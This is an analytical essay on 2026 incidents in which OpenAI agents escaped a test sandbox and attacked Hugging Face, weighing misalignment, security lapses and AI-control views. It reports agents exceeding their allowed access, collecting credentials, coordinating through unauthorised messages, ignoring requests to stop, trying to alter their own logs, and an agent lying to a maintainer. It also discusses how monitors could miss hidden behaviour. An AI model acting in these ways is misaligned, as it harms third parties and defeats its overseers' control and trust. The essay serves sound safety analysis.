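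*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) also mentions Australia's Medicare system, but only as one of many things on the internet that outsiders might break into, which is too little to support any account of how agents behave. The paper is more useful for its broader distinction between what agents have done and what remains hypothetical. They have broken out of test environments and into other people's systems, but they have not fully escaped their developers or infiltrated an organisation as an insider.

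### The case for misalignment

Many AI safety researchers see the attack as a failure of alignment that will get worse as agents become more capable and learn to hide their reasoning. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's training records. During a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and sent each other unauthorised messages. Training reinforced some of the probing, so the agents were learning this behaviour before they were given the hacking test.

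The agents' conduct also fits Bostrom's theory that agents with different goals will seek the same means. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials for the group. Karnofsky had left open why millions of copies of an AI system would act together. Here, agents with different tasks cooperated because they faced the same obstacle, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. But they were far from disciplined, and some ignored requests to stop interfering with other agents' work.

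Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 forecast of human-level AI, was one of the METR investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence, she calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Hindustan Times reports that Stuart Russell thinks similar events could easily happen in financial markets.

The evidence that misalignment will worsen with capability is weaker than the evidence that it exists. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but Greenblatt reports that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Part of that gap could come from how many agents OpenAI ran on each model, but the gap still suggests that how developers train a model matters as well as how capable it is.

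### The case for neglected precautions

Security practitioners mostly see the attack as a result of ordinary carelessness. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. One of its teams had seen the messages in late May, but the people who dealt with the crash in July did not understand their significance.

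OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not those in this test. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT.

These figures are good evidence that OpenAI could have prevented this attack, but weaker evidence that it could prevent the next one. OpenAI made its estimate after learning what had happened and improving its monitoring. A 100-fold reduction, if it applied equally to all 700 attackers, would still leave about seven, and it took only one agent to find the first credentials. OpenAI had also tested the sandbox, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws.

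The cases at Anthropic and AISI fit this reading in different ways. Anthropic could have prevented its incidents with a correctly sealed test. AISI had chosen to allow internet access because the risk seemed acceptable with earlier models, and it admits it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position between the other two. They agree with the security practitioners that the incidents are mainly a security problem, and that known methods would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. But they don't think existing practice will be enough for more capable agents. They want more work on AI control, which means keeping agents within limits even if the agents' goals are bad.

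They think extra money spent on control is likely to do more good than the same money spent on alignment. They say the money should go to research, tools that put the research to use, and changes within companies so that staff use the tools. They also want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do.

Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They prefer to ask which specific harms it could cause, and they consider cyberattacks urgent because an agent can carry one out by itself. They now think it plausible that better agents will give attackers the advantage over defenders.

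They also admit three mistakes in their original essay. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They underestimated how uneven AI's abilities would be, and so how quickly it could improve at hacking. And they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model.

The last admission does the most damage to their earlier argument that society can intervene at many steps before deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not reached customers, so employers, courts and regulators had no chance to intervene.

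Kapoor and Narayanan think other parts of their view have held up, above all what they call the continuity hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, dangerous behaviour will become noticeable while the harm is still small, so people will have time to respond. The agents of 2026 became notorious while they were still far from causing serious harm and still bad at hiding their traces. The public reacted fiercely, and OpenAI paused some of its training.

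The dates partly support the hypothesis. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs more than six weeks before the attack, so there was a warning, but the company did not act on it effectively. Even if the hypothesis is true, people will not be much safer unless companies respond to the small incidents.

Later systems may also hide such behaviour better. Known incidents are a biased sample because they exclude any agent that hid its actions successfully. Suppose investigators find ten incidents in a year. If they catch 90% of cases, about eleven happened, and if they catch 10%, about a hundred did. The ten known cases could look equally clumsy in both scenarios. OpenAI's agents already tried to alter their own records but failed, partly because they lacked access to the right ones. An agent with better access or more skill might succeed.

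### Old methods in new hands

In November 2026, an essay in the Breakthrough Journal argued that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. The two writers have long defended technology against environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe and say they have no special expertise in AI. They note that the agents used methods human hackers have used for decades. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, and OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured sandbox.

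This is a fair summary of the causes, but it isn't evidence against the safety researchers' view, because they also expect bad training to produce agents with bad goals. The essay calls misalignment incoherent because people apply the term both to a model that helps a user make a bioweapon and to one that ignores its instructions. This problem goes away if "misalignment" means only a mismatch with what developers or users intend, and helping a user make a bioweapon counts as misuse.

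The essay also compares the incidents to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype to its limits to find out how it fails. It points out that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, which is a good reason not to assume that ordinary chatbots are about to attack anyone. But test flights take place over empty land with pilots who accept the risk, and Hugging Face had not agreed to any risk.

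### The Hugging Face case on the three tests

The pathway test gives a mixed result. The harm came through exposed credentials and unpatched software, as in many earlier break-ins. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, from Silicon Prairies, gives a precedent even for a program that harms strangers by accident. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program to measure the size of the early internet. Because of a bug, it overwhelmed about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network.

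But Morris's program could only follow his instructions, whereas OpenAI's agents chose their own target, noted that the attack was probably unauthorised, and recruited others to help. There was no human attacker to deter or arrest, which is a good reason to call at least this part of the pathway new. It is still only part of what Carlsmith describes, because the agents were trying to pass a test and rarely tried to deceive people. The agent that lied to the maintainer in AISI's case is closer to Carlsmith's description.

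The attack does not qualify on scale or speed. Two companies dealt with it, and the damage was small. The timing is more worrying, because the agents went from finding the credentials to running code on Hugging Face's servers in about a day, while OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until 19 July. A similar attack on a hospital network could do much more harm in eight days.

Whether the incidents meet the criterion of failed defences depends on the defence. The sandbox failed, and so did rebuilding the shared service, since the agents had a new message board on the day the work was finished. Monitoring was never switched on for this test, so it cannot count as defeated, and OpenAI could begin stopping the agents once it knew about them. In AISI's case, the oldest defence, a careful human reviewer, worked, though AISI says that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people's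 vigilance.

### Evidence that would favour each reading

The case for misalignment would be stronger if an agent deceived its supervisors to gain access it didn't need, even though it had a solvable task, clear instructions to stay within it and working monitors. Neglected precautions would then be a poor explanation. Rising rates of such behaviour in successive models on the same test would be even stronger evidence, particularly if developers had trained each new model harder to avoid it.

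The security practitioners would look right if the incidents stopped once companies applied well-known precautions, even as agents became more capable. Kapoor and Narayanan's position predicts something in between, in which careful companies still have occasional incidents, catch them early and have to keep improving their controls. A disaster with no smaller incidents before it would be strong evidence against their continuity hypothesis.

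AISI could learn a good deal by repeating its experiment with correct instructions and an explicit ban on contacting outsiders. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the original 43 runs. If that rate still applied and the runs were independent, the chance of 20 runs in a row without such an action would be only about 1%. That result would therefore suggest that the changes had worked, though it would not show how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

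Investigations can also show which reading is better supported. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Developers may be able to fix the problem fairly easily if one faulty training run explains most of it, but the safety researchers' fears become more plausible if similar behaviour keeps appearing after different kinds of training.

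A long period without incidents would be the hardest evidence to interpret, because it could mean that agents had become safer, that controls had improved, or that agents had learned to avoid detection. Companies could narrow this down by planting known examples of bad behaviour in their records and counting how many their monitors find. A quiet year would be more reassuring if the monitors found 95 out of 100 than if they found 20. However, an agent trying to hide might be harder to catch than any planted example.
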